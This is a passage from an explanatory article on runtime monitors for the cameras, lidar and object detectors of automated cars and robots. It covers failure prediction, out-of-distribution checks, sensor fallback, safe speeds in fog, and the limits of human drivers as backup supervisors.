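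(1 − s)ᵏ

where k is larger for more dangerous problems. A single serious fault can therefore pull the whole score down. A covered lens of severity 0.5, with k at 1.84, lowers it from 1 to 0.28 even if nothing else is wrong.

Aher increased each kind of damage step by step and compared the health warning with the performance of a separate object detector. For seven of the twelve kinds, the detector eventually lost a fifth of its mAP, and the warning always came first, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. Three standard measures of image quality and the detector's confidence gave no early warning.

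The result has two weaknesses. The monitor gave warnings for the other five kinds of damage, none of which lowered the detector's mAP by as much as a fifth, so a driver might regard those warnings as false alarms. The lead is also measured in severity, not seconds. Fog that thickens over ten minutes would leave plenty of time to react, but a car leaving a tunnel into low sun goes from no glare to full glare almost at once.

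Without further training, Aher's network recognised fog, rain and snow in real photographs from the DAWN collection with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Taylor and colleagues also used DAWN, so a system can often recognise fog from camera images, but not with every method.

Recognising the conditions doesn't guarantee a good response. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor that adjusts a detector's threshold to suit the image's condition. In fog it set the threshold too low, and the extra false alarms outweighed the extra objects found. Under blur like frosted glass, the adjustment helped, but only about half as much when the monitor had not been trained on that kind of blur.

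### Signals from inside the detector

An image can look fine and still contain a pedestrian that the detector overlooks. Some monitors therefore try to predict the misses themselves.

A detector's confidence scores often can't reveal a missed object, because the detector never proposed the object and so gave it no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, found that low confidence was a worse guide than chance to a lidar detector's mistakes. This is probably because the detector makes more mistakes in crowded scenes, which also tend to contain at least one object that it detects with high confidence.

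Their own monitor, TRIM, reads the activity in the detector's early layers over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. It is meant to flag any frame in which the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained such a miss. The table shows how many false alarms it takes to catch a given share of these frames.

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
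|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the 95% setting, an alarm from TRIM raises the chance that the frame contains a miss from 15% to only 18%. Silence is more informative because it lowers that chance to under 4%, but TRIM is silent in only about a fifth of frames. A car could reasonably use TRIM to decide when to slow down a little, but not when to brake hard.

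TRIM could also predict misses up to 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it could detect current ones. This is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that misses an object now will often still miss it 1.5 seconds later. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as one signal among several, not as a safety system in itself.

Monitors for camera detectors have had better results on some data. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built a monitor that combines features from several layers of a detector. It failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the frames that contained a miss, depending on the dataset and the detector. The 3% result needs some caution because, in that test, a frame with a miss got a higher risk score than a frame without one only about 72% of the time. A monitor that ranks frames this poorly can normally catch 97% of the frames with a miss only by also flagging more than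 half of the frames without one.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a more general approach that flags inputs that differ from the training data. One method measures how far the network's features for a new image lie from those of the training images. A detector trained only on images taken in sunshine might flag images of a snowstorm this way.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish checking for inputs that are unfamiliar to the model from two other kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers specified, such as daylight or a certain speed range. The other tries to predict whether the model will fail on a particular input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that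 an input can be within the specified conditions and still be unfamiliar because the training data were incomplete. Dario and colleagues add that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, since models handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

An experiment on detecting people supports this. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used monitors to reject images in which a camera detector had probably missed someone. They set the monitors to reject 5% of the images with no missed people, then measured the share of people that the detector found in the remaining images.

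| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three out-of-distribution methods | 65.1% to 65.5% | 67.3% to 68.3% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the out-of-distribution methods hardly helped, because most of the images in which the detector missed someone weren't unusual. The trained monitor, which compares the detector's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, removed 57% of the misses from the accepted images. It removed only 16% in bad weather, when a car would need it most. Rejecting an image doesn't locate the person the detector missed, so the car still has to slow down or use another sensor.

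A familiar input can also lack the information needed to detect a hazard. A photograph of a hot steel pan doesn't show that the pan is hot, but it resembles thousands of training images, so an out-of-distribution monitor is unlikely to flag it.

### Other sensors, earlier frames and maps

A second sensor can reveal a blind spot that the first can't detect. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) treats each comparison, such as between the obstacles detected by lidar and those detected by camera, as a diagnostic test, and combines many tests to work out which part has failed. But *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) notes that agreement doesn't prove the parts are working, since several faulty units can give the same wrong result.

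*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using earlier frames to decide which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. Software would predict the current scene from the previous frames and the car's own movement, then compare each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera suddenly stops matching the prediction and the radar doesn't, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This works best for sudden faults. If fog thickens slowly, each frame looks much like the one before, and the prediction gets worse along with the camera's images. The check could also mistake a real hazard for a fault, since the prediction wouldn't include a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

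*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines such signals on a robot in a smoke-filled tunnel. A network trained only on lidar data from a clear run learned to reproduce twelve measurements, including the number of laser points, how densely they were packed and how far the lidar's position estimate was from the radar's. When the network reproduced them unusually badly, the robot switched to navigating by radar.

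In one run through smoke, the robot switched from lidar to radar 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped completely. When the team left out measurements of the number and spread of lidar points, it switched only 5 seconds before. The lidar-based position eventually strayed by about 18 kilometres on average, while the combined system stayed within about a metre of the radar's estimate. In the two clear runs, the robot never switched unnecessarily.

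The evidence is limited to four runs, one of which supplied the training data, and nobody had an independent record of the robot's true position. The method also reacts slowly, because each judgement uses 100 lidar scans, which take about 20 seconds to collect. That may be fine for a slow robot in gradually thickening smoke, but a car on a motorway covers 600 metres in that time.

In the other smoke run, the lidar stopped sending data. The network couldn't detect this because it runs only when a new scan arrives. Mukherjee and colleagues had added a timer that switches to radar whenever the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Any monitor that runs only when new data arrives needs a timer like this.

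A map provides a more direct way to check how far the camera can see. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera detects it, the camera can see at least that far in that direction. If several expected signs fail to appear, something is probably wrong with the camera, the map or the car's estimate of its position. However, road signs are large, bright and reflective, so a camera that can detect one at 80 metres may still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at 40. A lorry can also hide a sign, and many rural roads have few signs.

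### What a camera can detect about itself

Dirt and glare make a camera's images look different from those of an ordinary empty scene, so the images themselves can reveal the problem. Other blind spots leave little or no sign.

| Blind spot | Sign in the camera's own images |
|---|---|
| Mud on the lens | A blurred patch that stays put while the scene moves |
| Low sun | Large areas at the maximum brightness |
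| Fog or smoke | Low contrast, especially in the distance |
| Frozen video | Identical frames or old time stamps |
| Camera knocked out of line | Horizon or lane markings in the wrong place |
| Flickering brake light | Lamp lit in some frames and dark in others |
| Clear glass door | A frame or faint reflection, if there is one |
| Hot steel pan | None |

The last row follows from the limit in the first section, because a monitor that receives only the camera image performs another calculation on the same reading.

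The kitchen robot's engineers know this in advance, so they can program the robot to treat "no hot pan detected" as no information whenever the camera is its only source.

### Slowing down and stopping

Aher suggests a graded response for a car that detects a blinded sensor. A moderately low health score would make the car leave a longer gap, check its other sensors or hand over some of its functions. A very low one would make it alert the driver, ask the driver to take over or bring itself to a safe state. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes designs in which the software for this last step runs on its own small processor, so that it keeps working even if the main computer stalls.

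Slowing down helps because a car is safe only if it can stop within the distance it can see. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a, it needs

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. Setting this equal to the sight distance d and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With 40 metres of visibility, a 1-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle can travel at up to 16.7 metres per second, or about 60 km/h, and still stop within the visible distance. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the maximum speed falls to 46 km/h.

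*FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, sets visibility at about 165 metres in light fog, 100 in moderate fog and 50 in dense fog. On a dry road, the same formula gives maximum speeds of 140, 105 and 69 km/h. If a car entered the dense fog at 100 km/h and a stationary lorry came into view 50 metres ahead, the car would still hit it at about 80 km/h.

These limits are optimistic because an object at the limit of visibility keeps only 5% of its contrast, and a detector may need more. If it needs 20%, its sight distance in the dense fog is 27 metres and its safe speed is about 47 km/h.

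Warning time matters as well. A car slowing gently from 110 to 69 km/h, at 2 m/s², needs nearly 6 seconds and 140 metres. Ideally, it would start slowing before it reached the fog, while its images are still mostly clear. A monitor that gives a warning only once the camera is blind leaves only hard braking, which is dangerous if the traffic behind can't see either.

A robot arm can usually stop where it is when a sensor fails, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog becomes an obstacle that other drivers may not see. The car has to reach the hard shoulder or an exit, and it needs some working sensors to get there.

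### Handing over to a person

The other option is to ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

A meta-analysis of 520 cases found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. If a driver takes that long to take over instead of 1 second, the safe speed at 40 metres of visibility falls from 60 to 40 km/h. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars averaged 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably trained testers who expected problems, so the shorter time may not apply to ordinary owners.

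An average also understates the danger, because some drivers take far longer. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would take about 8 seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres in that time. Drivers may also touch the brake before they have understood the situation.

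The type of alert can affect how quickly people take over. In another experiment, people watching a video took over in an average of 2.42 seconds after a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds when vibration was added. This is relevant to the silent yellow message that Tesla adopted in 2024. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much time passes between fog or glare first becoming visible, the system recognizing it, the alert, and the system switching off.

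Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. If the request to take over comes very early, drivers may see no problem, take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Complacency and false alarms

Drivers who supervise a reliable system tend to stop checking it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people performed a flight simulation in which an automatic system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer of these misses if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. A driver who only watches the road may therefore be less prone to it, though the sessions lasted only half an hour.

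Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act when the car misses a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object even though they were looking at it, and many had apparently expected the car to deal with it. Many cars now check the driver's eyes and hands, but those checks would not have caught this.

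False alarms also weaken supervision, because people respond less often when fewer alarms are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. When TRIM is set to catch 95% of frames with a miss, only 18% of its alarms are correct. A driver who matched that rate would respond to about 18% of the alarms and act on only about 17% of the frames with a miss. The study used a laboratory task, and a driver who can look up and check the road might respond more often. Still, lowering a monitor's threshold to catch more misses could lead the driver to act on fewer of them.

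### Looking through the same fog

Whether a driver is an independent check depends on what has blinded the sensor. If mud covers the camera, the driver can still see clearly through the windscreen. The same is true if a network has learned to ignore one of its sensors, or doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. In these cases an attentive driver is probably the best backup the car has.

Fog and low sun affect both a camera-based detector and the driver supervising it. Suppose that in clear air each misses 1 obstacle in 100, and that their errors are independent in both clear air and fog. In clear air, 1 obstacle in 10,000 gets past both. In fog, if the detector misses 60% and the driver 30%, 18% get past both, or 1,800 times as many. A radar would be a more independent check than the driver.

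Unlike many detectors, drivers can usually tell when they are in fog. They may misjudge their speed, as the simulator studies showed, but they know that they can't see far and that an empty view is little evidence of a clear road. To act on this when supervising a car, they need to know that its sensors are impaired too. Molloy and McDermid argue that even trained drivers may not know whether or why a sensor is failing, and that a software update can change the car's behaviour overnight. They consider it neither reasonable nor ethical to rely on drivers to supervise automated lane-keeping systems that let them look away from the road.

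Remote supervisors are even less independent if they watch through the vehicle's own cameras. Mud on the lens blocks their view too, and they can mistake a frozen picture for a quiet street. A person standing in the kitchen might feel the heat from the steel pan before the robot picks it up, but an operator watching the robot's colour video would have no more information about the pan's temperature than the robot does.
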